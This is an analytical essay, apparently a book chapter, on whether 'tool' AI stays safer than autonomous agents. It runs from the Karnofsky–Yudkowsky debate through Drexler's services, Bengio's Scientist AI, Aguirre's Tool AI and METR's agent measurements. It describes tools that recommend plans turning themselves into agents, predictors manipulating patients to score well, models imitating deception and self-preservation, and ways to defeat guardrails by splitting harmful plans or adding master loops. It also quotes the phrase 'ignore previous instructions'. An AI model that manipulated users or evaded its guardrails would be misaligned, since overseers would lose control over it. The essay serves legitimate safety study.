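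Tallinn at first assumed that an oracle of the last kind would need special mechanisms to restrain it. Karnofsky asked why his two-line program, which only predicts and prints, would need any. Tallinn accepted the correction but still thought the arrangement would be unstable, whatever kept the oracle restrained. Someone could add a master loop, deliberately or by mistake. The loop might also query the oracle for improvements to its own code and install them, making the oracle self-improving. He thought a self-improving oracle was more likely anyway, because he expected developers to use early versions to build later ones.

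Karnofsky soon conceded that such a loop was probably easy to write. Tallinn had shown that nobody can tell whether a system is a tool by examining its predictor alone, because the system's behaviour depends on what people connect to the predictor. But unlike an agent, a predictor takes no action until someone adds a loop.

Tallinn also expected competition to make the loop attractive, because rival groups would want to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people, improve their predictions and sabotage one another. Karnofsky agreed, but considered this largely irrelevant because he expected the first reckless owner to win. His answer depends on one group getting a decisive lead. If several groups stay close, even careful owners fall behind each time their systems wait for approval.

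Tallinn also worried that the calculation might be dangerous even if nobody acted on the result. He asked what would prevent side effects if someone gave an oracle an extremely hard mathematical question. A system that sought the answer by any means might try to turn the whole planet into computing hardware. Karnofsky saw no such danger in a function that takes stored data and returns a prediction. He is right about the function he described, but Tallinn argued that nobody knew whether a function powerful enough to qualify as AGI would be that simple.

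At the end of the exchange, Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as at least 99 percent confidence that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no side effects such as manipulative answers, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said that this was not exactly his view but might be close enough. Tallinn put the chance of all three below 10 percent because so many things had to go right, and probably below 1 percent once he considered other evidence. If the three conditions were independent and each had a 90 percent chance, the chance of all three would be 0.9³, or about 73 percent. For the combined chance to reach 99 percent, each would need a probability of about 99.7 percent.

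This is a good reason not to assume that tools will make all other safety research unnecessary, which was the question that mattered for the Institute's funding, but it does not measure how dangerous tools are compared with agents.

### Plans that turn the tool into an agent

Tallinn imagined a person adding the loop. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong argued that the tool itself might recommend something similar. A user might ask for the best plan to achieve a goal with their money, energy and influence. The AI is another valuable resource they have. Armstrong argued that for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and that this plan becomes better as the AI becomes more intelligent.

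For this to happen, the program's search only has to give the highest score to a plan that uses the AI as an agent, even if the program has no desire for independence. The plan might not mention this use directly. It could be a complicated project that makes the AI an agent as a side effect, or one that leads people to consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice.

One reader replied that a user could tell the tool to make a million paperclips and stop, which would give it no reason to create an agent that would keep making them. Armstrong answered that an instruction to "suggest a plan and stop" ends the tool's calculation but does not limit what the plan sets in motion. The reader's instruction instead limits the result, which can rule out an open-ended agent, but only if programmers state the limit correctly.

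The argument also depends on which actions the tool considers. A route planner will never recommend turning itself into an agent, because it considers only routes, but a tool that can recommend any action open to its user might. The user can still refuse a plan that openly proposes building an agent, so the greatest danger comes from plans that hide this or describe it badly. Armstrong acknowledged that his conclusion held in a toy example, and that the real question was how far it applied to actual systems.

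### Whether a dangerous tool is still safer than an agent

Some LessWrong readers complained that Yudkowsky had answered a stronger claim than Karnofsky made. Karnofsky had written that tools were dangerous but much safer than agents. One reader argued that Yudkowsky had picked out an extraordinarily powerful kind of tool, shown that it might behave like an agent, and used this to dismiss a much larger range of designs. The reader pointed out that Google Maps exists and does not conduct original research or write its own code. Another reader asked how anyone knew that the dangerous designs were only a small part of the range, since they might include every tool powerful enough to be interesting.

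The complaint is fair as a defence of ordinary software and narrow AI, but less so as a defence of Google Maps AGI, which Karnofsky himself had described as vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. Yudkowsky could reasonably ask how such a machine would search for plans and explain them. But his examples show only that a tool can be unsafe, which Karnofsky had already accepted. They don't show that it would be as dangerous as an agent.

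Suppose a tool and an agent use the same planner, and 10 percent of its plans would cause serious harm. The agent carries out every plan. If the tool's user rejects half of the harmful ones, 5 percent of all plans cause harm. If the display hides every danger, 10 percent do, the same as for the agent. The tool could be worse if the display itself caused harm, as in the disease example, or if developers relied on the user to catch mistakes and took less care over the planner. If carelessness raised the share of harmful plans to 20 percent and the user rejected only a quarter of them, 15 percent of all plans would cause harm.

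*Tools versus agents* gives an example in which human involvement helps. An agent could carry out a plan to kill everyone one at a time. A tool would gain nothing by recommending that plan, because people would stop following it after the first few deaths. But Armstrong also saw a danger in the plans that remained, which people would not want to stop or could not stop in time. He concluded that a tool seemed slightly safer than an agent, "but not by much".

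Yudkowsky did not rule out that a tool might be the best design, but he thought only specialists in Friendly AI could properly judge whether it was. Both designs need a model of the world and a way to identify the user within it. He granted that a tool that never modified itself would remove one part of the work, but he doubted that anyone could build a smarter-than-human oracle that way.

He also questioned Karnofsky's estimate that a carefully checked Friendly agent would have more than a 90 percent chance of causing catastrophe. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked what Karnofsky could know in advance that all the experts checking the design would miss. Neither man gave a comparable estimate for a tool.

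## Later proposals for general AI without autonomy

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about a single program that searches through plans and reports the best one. Later writers looked for other ways to get very capable AI that would not act on its own. Eric Drexler proposed dividing general ability among many limited systems, and Boaz Barak argued that most of the intelligence in AI comes from models that only predict. Yoshua Bengio wants to train a predictor without giving it goals. Anthony Aguirre wants laws that stop companies from combining autonomy with broad and superhuman ability.

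### General ability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler objected to picturing advanced AI as a mind with goals. He preferred to describe AI systems by the tasks they perform for people, which he called services. A translation system, for example, can draw on extensive knowledge of the world and still do nothing but translate. On this view, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services, because the collection includes services that develop new ones when no existing service meets a customer's need.

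Drexler explained rapid improvement in the same way. AI research consists of tasks, so developers can automate it task by task. One service might propose a training method, another might write the code and a third might test the result. If the method works, developers can use it to build better versions of all three services. Each improvement speeds up the next, much as in Hanson's story about UberTool, but no program rewrites itself. Drexler concluded that an intelligence explosion does not need a self-modifying agent.

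Tallinn had expected competition to push people out of this process. Drexler answered that people can guide and monitor AI research without taking part in every step. He therefore thought basic research could move fast without sacrificing safety, while applications that act in the world raised other concerns. The distinction is sensible for a new training algorithm, which has little effect until someone uses it, but it is less reassuring when the research consists of building and testing systems that can act.

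Drexler also partly answered Yudkowsky's worry about slanted reports. Suppose developers reward a medical adviser program for the number of patients who recover. Treatment A cures 80 percent of the people who take it, but only 30 of every 100 patients agree to it. Treatment B cures 50 percent, and everyone accepts it. If nobody recovers untreated, recommending A to 100 patients produces 24 recoveries and recommending B produces 50. But if the program can frighten 90 of them into choosing A, 72 recover, so the reward favours frightening them. Drexler proposed judging advice by what would happen if the client followed it, which gives A a score of 80 and B a score of 50 however the program words its advice.

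This removes the reward for persuasion, although programmers still have to define what counts as a clear explanation. Drexler also conceded that competition might favour systems whose messages appeal to people for the wrong reasons.

Drexler treated agents as one kind of product that services could supply, and he accepted that his services could make dangerous general agents easier to build. But he argued that self-modifying agents would become less useful as they became easier to build, because services would already do what people wanted such agents to do. He thought these agents would probably appear in a world that already had superintelligent services, which people could use to reduce the danger. This would ease the problem of controlling agents, in his view, but not solve it.

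The main difficulty with Drexler's proposal is that people often want a result that takes several services. A patient needs a diagnosis, an appointment and a way to pay. If a program connects these services and decides what to do next, the patient is using something very like an agent, even though each service is limited. Drexler argued that a system of services is not equivalent to a single agent with a utility function. That is true when different people direct the services toward different ends, but it is less clear when a single program coordinates them all for one purpose.

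Drexler also expected developers to build broad ability by combining narrow skills. General-purpose language models are evidence against this prediction, since a single network can translate, write code and answer medical questions. His description fits the way many companies use these models better than the way developers make them.

### Prediction as the main source of intelligence

Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, made a narrower claim in response to an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, which argued that agents would outcompete tools. Barak agreed that people would build useful agents, and he did not insist that a human approve their actions, but he expected tools and agents to specialise. He thought training a model to predict a fixed body of data was hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence.

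One reason to believe this is the amount of feedback each kind of training provides. A language model trained on a page of a thousand words makes about a thousand predictions and gets feedback on each one. An agent that takes a thousand actions to finish a task may receive only a single score at the end, from which it can learn little about which actions helped.

Barak's example was GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. He compared its pretrained predictor to a forklift, and said that the predictor had taken 99.9 percent of the computation and the rest had gone into a light "adapter" that made it a useful chatbot. He expected agents, too, to rely mostly on very large predictors.

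If Barak is right, there is less reason for Karnofsky's 2016 worry that developers might find it easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool, because the most capable part of the agent is a predictor that people can also use on its own. But the share of computation doesn't measure influence over behaviour. A small amount of extra training can turn a model that continues text into one that follows orders, and a short program can then let it spend money. If the agent layer is thin, it is also easy to add, which supports Tallinn's argument about the master loop. The 99.9 percent figure describes one early chatbot, and the share falls when developers use more of their computation for reinforcement learning.

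### Scientist AI

Barak's predictor learns mostly from text that people wrote for their own purposes. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montréal, considers that dangerous because a model that learns to write as people do may also learn to imitate their deceptions and their drive for self-preservation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain human behaviour instead of imitating it.

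The design combines a world model with an inference machine. The world model generates theories that could explain the available observations and weights each one by how well it explains them. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and uses the weighted theories to calculate the probability that the answer is correct.

Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug will seriously harm a patient. One theory, with a weight of 70 percent, implies a 1 percent chance of harm. A rival theory, with a weight of 30 percent, implies a 40 percent chance. The inference machine gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.127, or about 13 percent. If it used only the leading theory, it would give 1 percent, and the doctor might go ahead. Bengio and his co-authors want the machine to keep less likely theories in the calculation because confident mistakes can be catastrophic.

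They argued that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning the actions open to a system. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only report probabilities. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that something must steer a machine toward good answers. Training does this in Scientist AI by rewarding theories that explain the data. Each question has only one correct probability given the data and the starting assumptions, so a perfectly trained system, which real training only approximates, could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

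Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by putting a master loop around it. Their defence was a guardrail, a second copy of Scientist AI that estimates how much harm a question or answer could cause and blocks it if the risk is too high. They also proposed using the guardrail to check the actions of ordinary AI agents. They did not think technical measures would be enough without laws and treaties.

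A guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find plans whose dangers the guardrail misses. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said he wanted to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. The need for this funding is a serious practical obstacle, because the agents' developers already train at that scale.

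### LawZero's safety case

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Its main technical publication of 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues), gives a mathematical argument that training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor under certain conditions. The paper leaves empirical validation to future work.

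One condition is that the training data must record statements as claims, not as facts. If a Flat Earth website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the data record only that the website made the claim, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. Similarly, a malicious instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words, not an order to follow. The researchers specified what this conversion must achieve but did not give a finished algorithm for it. They also assumed that the predictor would learn to separate facts from claims in subjects where most of the evidence is what people have said.

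Another condition is that training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people read its answers. This addresses Yudkowsky's problem of harmful forecasts that come true because people believe them. LawZero's predictor would learn from a fixed set of past observations, so training would not reward it for a forecast of death that came true by frightening patients into giving up treatment.

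Part of the problem remains because a forecast can influence the outcome it predicts. Once patients have read them, a forecast that 60 percent will recover and a forecast that 3 percent will recover might both prove accurate. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to separate code, which people can inspect and which can select the less harmful one. Someone still has to define harm, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a very difficult question that they do not resolve.

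The guardrail compares the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it doesn't. It converts each chance p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the chance of harm without the answer is 1 percent. An answer that raises the chance to 2 percent adds about 0.70 to the log-odds, so the guardrail blocks it. An answer that raises the chance to 1.2 percent adds only about 0.18 and gets through. But ten answers that each added 0.18 would raise the chance of harm to about 6 percent. The researchers recognise this problem and have to assume separately that the whole series of answers stays safe. This assumption is very important for a master loop, which may submit thousands of questions.

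Their central result has a simple form:

```
chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R
```

To define R, the researchers group untrained, randomly initialised predictors by how closely their answers match the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The inequality follows easily from these definitions, but it is hard to show that C and R are small, and nobody can compute either directly in practice.

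The researchers expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe, large-scale harm, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000 errors.

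The researchers note that their theorem does not assume that errors are independent, but the calculation behind the tiny number does. The same network evaluates every reply, so a single faulty rule, such as treating flattery as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a thousand had that rule, R would be at least 0.001. The case for a small R is therefore much stronger for harms that need many unrelated mistakes than for harms that could follow from a single mistake.

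They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that points toward dangerous predictors. That is a good reason to expect that training won't select for danger directly, but danger could still be linked by accident to something that training rewards. They suggest that others test this by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, although finding none would not prove it.

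LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the safety case, also describes the limits of that case. The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It therefore does not address Karnofsky's main worry, a malicious owner, or Tallinn's master loop.

In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports a larger award, in Canadian dollars, that will pay for more researchers and dedicated computing infrastructure. Training and evaluation at scale could show whether this kind of predictor can match ordinary language models, which the mathematical argument cannot settle.

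### Preventing a dangerous combination by law

Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that is concerned with the risks of powerful technologies and backs LawZero. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) located the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, a program that predicts protein shapes is highly capable but narrow, and a chatbot can be general and capable while a person directs each step. Aguirre would let developers build powerful systems of all these kinds, which he calls "Tool AI", but not systems with all three properties at or above the level of the best humans.

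He proposed that governments require companies to report the computation they use to train and run AI, and set hard limits on both. A limit on training would restrict how capable a model can become, and a limit on running it would restrict how fast it can work. Only a few companies make the specialised chips used for this computation, so governments could enforce the limits through those companies and through security features in the chips.

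Aguirre would also make developers who combine all three properties in one system strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm their systems cause even if nobody could prove negligence. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt from strict liability. Developers would have to provide extensive safety guarantees before building the most dangerous systems, while less powerful ones would face lighter rules.

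These measures address the race for power more directly than Karnofsky, who had not worked out how to stop reckless developers. Strict liability would make an agent more expensive to deploy than a tool, which could give a company a commercial reason to choose the tool.

The limits on computation are less precise because they restrict large tools as well as large agents. A master loop needs very little computation of its own, so a model that is legal as a tool could become autonomous after regulators have approved it. The limits also become less effective as training methods improve. If training became twice as efficient every year, a developer could get eight times as much from the same computation after three years, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. Aguirre accepted that long-term control would require international agreements and that the political will for his measures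 was missing.

### How each proposal fares against a master loop

| Proposal | Sense of "tool" it keeps | What enforces it | Could a user defeat it with a master loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | No goals beyond the assigned task | Limits on each service's task, information and resources | Yes, by having a program direct many services toward one aim |
| Barak's predictors | The predictor alone has no power to act, but the finished product may | Nothing except the efficiency of training on fixed data | Yes, and Barak expects people to build agents on top of predictors |
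| Scientist AI | No goals, and no power to act beyond reporting probabilities | The training method and the guardrail | Yes, by removing the guardrail or splitting a harmful plan into questions that pass it |
| Aguirre's Tool AI | Human control over systems that are both general and highly capable | Limits on computation, liability and regulation | Yes, although whoever built the combination could be liable for any harm |

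How easily a loop succeeds depends partly on who runs the model. If a company hosts it, every question passes through the company's computers, so the company can keep the guardrail in place, look for questions that together form a dangerous plan, and cut off the user. Someone with their own copy of the model can delete the guardrail and run the loop in private. Bengio's and Aguirre's proposals are therefore much stronger if developers keep the most capable models on their own computers, but a developer that wants an agent can still add the loop.

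## Whether tools have turned into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the 2016 essay that Barak was answering, Gwern predicted that most developers would want that loop. He argued that agents would be cheaper and faster than tools because they do not wait for people. He also argued that they would be more intelligent, because choosing what to look at, compute and learn from is a kind of action. By late 2026 AI companies were building and selling agents in large numbers, although much of the agents' ability came from a kind of training that Gwern had expected to fall behind.

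### Cost and speed

Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole process gains when one part of it gets faster. Suppose a part takes up a share p of the total time, and an engineer makes that part s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by this factor:

```
speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)
```

Even if s is infinite, the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). Gwern's example is a trading program whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision. Here p is 0.5, so improving the program can at most double the firm's speed, a limit that doesn't apply to a rival with no supervisor.

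Human review also takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes 50 minutes to draft a report and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Dropping the check cuts the total from 60 minutes to 50, making the work 1.2 times as fast. If a better AI drafts the report in 5 minutes, dropping the check cuts the total from 15 minutes to 5, making the work three times as fast. Tallinn had predicted that rival groups would want to stop waiting for people, and this arithmetic suggests that the pressure to do so grows with the AI's ability.

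Gwern added that at some point the person may stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, by his account, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

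He accepted that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many copies failing together might slow the change. A rough calculation suggests which actions people will keep checking. Suppose a check takes $1 of someone's time, one action in 1,000 would do serious harm, and the person catches half of the harmful ones. Checking is then worthwhile only if the average harm costs more than $2,000. A bad edit to a backed-up file costs far less than that, while a mistaken transfer from a company account may cost far more. People will therefore probably stop requiring approval for low-stakes, reversible actions first. The owner may also ignore harm to others, which is a reason to expect too little checking without rules such as the strict liability that Aguirre proposed.

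### Choosing what to learn

Gwern thought the argument about intelligence mattered more. A learning system can decide which part of its input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on, how to design its own network and which experiments to run. He collected results from many areas of machine learning in which systems that made such choices did better than those that treated everything alike.

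A program that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a chemist wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a compound breaks down, and each test shows only whether it broke down at one temperature. A program that learns from tests at random temperatures needs roughly a thousand of them, but one that picks each temperature after seeing the last result needs only ten, because each test can halve the remaining range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In the general form that Gwern cites, the number of examples needed to reach an error rate ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

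His example of learning by acting is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. It first learned to predict human players' moves, which brought it to professional level. It then played against itself, explored positions that appeared in no human game, and became far better than any person.

These examples are weaker evidence against tool AI than they seem. In the chemist's case, the program could recommend each temperature and leave her to run the test, which is how Karnofsky wanted a tool to collect data. She would approve ten tests instead of a thousand, because the gain comes from choosing each test well, which a tool can do. Gwern's list also includes attention, a mechanism that lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input. Nearly every language model uses attention, including models that only predict text, and it doesn't let them act on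 anything outside the calculation. Even AlphaGo, which learned by playing, can suggest a move and leave a person to decide whether to make it.

The argument is much stronger when learning takes millions of quick trials, because nobody can approve each one. But in that case it applies more to how developers train a system than to what they let it do afterwards.

### The proof that an agent can always match a tool

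Gwern also offered what he called a "trivial proof". An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can restrict itself to reporting, and it can do other things as well. If T is the set of behaviours open to the tool and A is the larger set open to the agent, then A contains T, and so:

```
best result in A ≥ best result in T
```

The inequality is correct for the best behaviour available, but training may not find that behaviour. Gwern himself said that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting does not help, and a long enough future to make up for what it loses by exploring. Suppose an agent tries 100 actions at $10 each and finds one that is worth 50 cents more per use than the tool's report. It has spent $1,000, so it comes out ahead only after 2,000 uses. For a job that comes up 500 times, the tool is the better choice. Barak's case for prediction was largely about such losses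 from exploring.

The proof assumes that the score includes everything the user cares about. If the score leaves something out, a larger set of actions contains more ways to score well while doing harm, and a tool's user at least has a chance to notice the problem before anything happens. The proof also compares an agent with a tool on its own, although a tool normally has a user who can act on its advice and may have information that the program lacks. So the proof is weak evidence about which systems people will choose. Amdahl's law is considerably better evidence, because it applies even when the agent is no more intelligent than the tool.

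### General ability from predicting text

For several years, the most general AI systems were trained to predict fixed data, the method that Gwern expected agents to surpass. GPT-3 learned to predict text, and that training alone let it translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple programs. Unlike Karnofsky's pseudocode, it had no list of possible actions to score, and nobody had trained it to achieve anything in the world.

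People write a great deal about pursuing goals. They negotiate, plan journeys and describe how they fixed a broken program. A model trained to predict such text learns to continue it, so given "the engineer read the error message and then typed", it produces a plausible command. In a later addition to his essay, Gwern wrote that the danger of planning inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents. Pretraining, the initial training on text, therefore gave models a broad knowledge of the world and the ability to suggest a sensible next step, but it did not ensure that they could carry out fifty such steps in a row.

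### Why the loops of 2023 stalled

AutoGPT and similar programs ran GPT-4 inside Tallinn's master loop, where it divided a goal into tasks and attempted them one at a time. Programmers found the loop easy to write, and some had connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of its release in 2020. The programs would start almost any job, but on long ones they tended to lose track of the task, repeat themselves or stop before finishing.

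Small error rates can explain much of this. If a model gets each step right with probability q and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability qⁿ. When q is 95 percent, it finishes a ten-step job about 60 percent of the time and a fifty-step job about 8 percent of the time. When q is 99.5 percent, it finishes the fifty-step job about 78 percent of the time. The loop does not raise q. An agent can recover if it notices its mistakes, so the formula underestimates how often a good agent succeeds, but early models often treated their own errors as facts and built on them.

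### Training on results

OpenAI released its first "reasoning model", o1, in December 2024, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025 every major general-purpose model had received this kind of training.

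The same method can teach a model to use software. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model continues until it reports that the job is finished. An automatic test then scores the whole attempt. The attempt can still pass if the model notices an error and fixes it, but usually fails if the model ignores the error. Training therefore strengthens the habit of recovering from mistakes, which is what the loops of 2023 most needed.

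Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted that reasoning models had improved in 2025 largely without larger training runs. Over roughly the first eight months of that year, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 40 minutes to more than two hours. This is fairly good evidence that the later training produced much of the gain. But developers were also improving their data and the programs around the models, so the comparison isn't controlled.

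Developers rarely publish what share of their computation goes to reinforcement learning, so the current figure is uncertain, though it is larger than it was for Barak's example, GPT-3.5. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of spending. This implies that the share was still fairly small when the post appeared.

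Progress should slow as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of the budget. If it takes 1 unit out of 100, a tenfold increase raises the total to only 109, but if it already takes 50, the same increase raises the total to 550. The early gains therefore added much less to the budget than later gains of the same size will, unless developers find more efficient methods.

Today's agents still run in a loop much like AutoGPT's, with better tools and a better memory of earlier steps. The loop lets the model act, pretraining provides most of its knowledge, and reinforcement learning has made it much more likely to finish what it starts. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, so developers cannot simply choose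 to get a docile tool. Longer tasks do require more initiative, but an agent can persist at a task without having any aim beyond it. Finding out whether agents have such aims requires testing what they do when a task conflicts with a wider goal.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a non-profit, produces the best-known measurements of agents' progress. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model running in a loop with access to tools, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its chance of success on the curve is 50 percent.

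| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 (METR added an early version in May) | at least 16 hours |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and those for o1 and Opus 4.6 are rounded figures from Lee. GPT-5's horizon is about 61 times GPT-4's, which is nearly six doublings in 29 months, or about one every five months.

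Horizons at 80 percent success are much shorter. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours at 50 percent, but only 1 hour and 3 minutes at 80 percent. A curve through those two points has the form

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)
```

where t is the task length, h is the 50 percent horizon of 14.5 hours, and k is about 0.53. It gives a four-hour task a 66 percent chance of success. If a company linked ten one-hour tasks, each with an 80 percent chance, and the failures were independent, all ten would succeed only about 11 percent of the time. Someone who checks the work between tasks can improve those odds a lot, which gives companies a practical reason to keep people involved even when the agent is fast.

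These percentages are averages over quite different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that a horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent works unattended. The professionals it hires start each task without background knowledge, much like a new employee, so someone who already knows the project would often be faster.

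The estimates have become very uncertain for the best models, because few of METR's tasks are too hard for them. For Opus 4.6, Lee reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using when it added Mythos Preview. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

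The estimated growth rate also depends on which tasks are used. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparently rapid growth between GPT-4 and o1 may have come from crossing this range, where longer tasks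 are barely harder.

Witkin went further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the measure is almost no guide to whether AI will replace workers. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people and seldom penalize mistakes, and METR timed only a small and unrepresentative group of professionals. These are good reasons not to assume that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can do a day and a half of somebody's job, but weaker reasons to doubt that agents have improved, because GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 attempted the same kind of tasks and Opus 4.6 did far better.

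METR addressed part of this criticism in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its employees considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning was driving the gains, since it works best where a computer can check the answer.

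Figures from inside AI companies also suggest that ordinary work is harder for AI than the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared horizons projected from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own use of AI. He found that the length of task OpenAI's systems completed inside the company at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted, and he concluded that the gap was widening. This is one commentator's analysis comparing messy everyday work with well-specified test tasks, so it is weak evidence of the gap's exact size. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, which is consistent with the direction of Naam's result.

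### How much people let agents do

Companies have adopted agents quickly but unevenly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), based on a McKinsey survey, found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent. Tinkoff and colleagues added that organisations were still trying to capture more of the benefits workers get from using AI individually.

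A firm that is "scaling" agents may be doing so in only one department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12 percent of all survey respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11 percent in knowledge management, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing. The survey drew 1,719 responses in May and June 2026 and relied on respondents' accounts of their own employers. It is good evidence that large firms want agents, but not that agents have made those firms more profitable.

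*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on how closely people supervise agents. The figures come from one company with a commercial interest in the subject, and mostly concern its programming agent, Claude Code. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless users changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people with around 750 sessions.

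More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a person's instruction and stopping.) They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. That can work well when a person can undo a mistake, but it offers little protection against actions that do immediate damage. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions its customers' agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, and that 73 percent had some human involvement. Those estimates rely on Claude's classifications of the actions, and Anthropic cannot see what happens inside its customers' systems.

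Humans were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes tedious when there are hundreds of them, so people tend to stop doing it on the tasks where the agent's work is hardest to follow.

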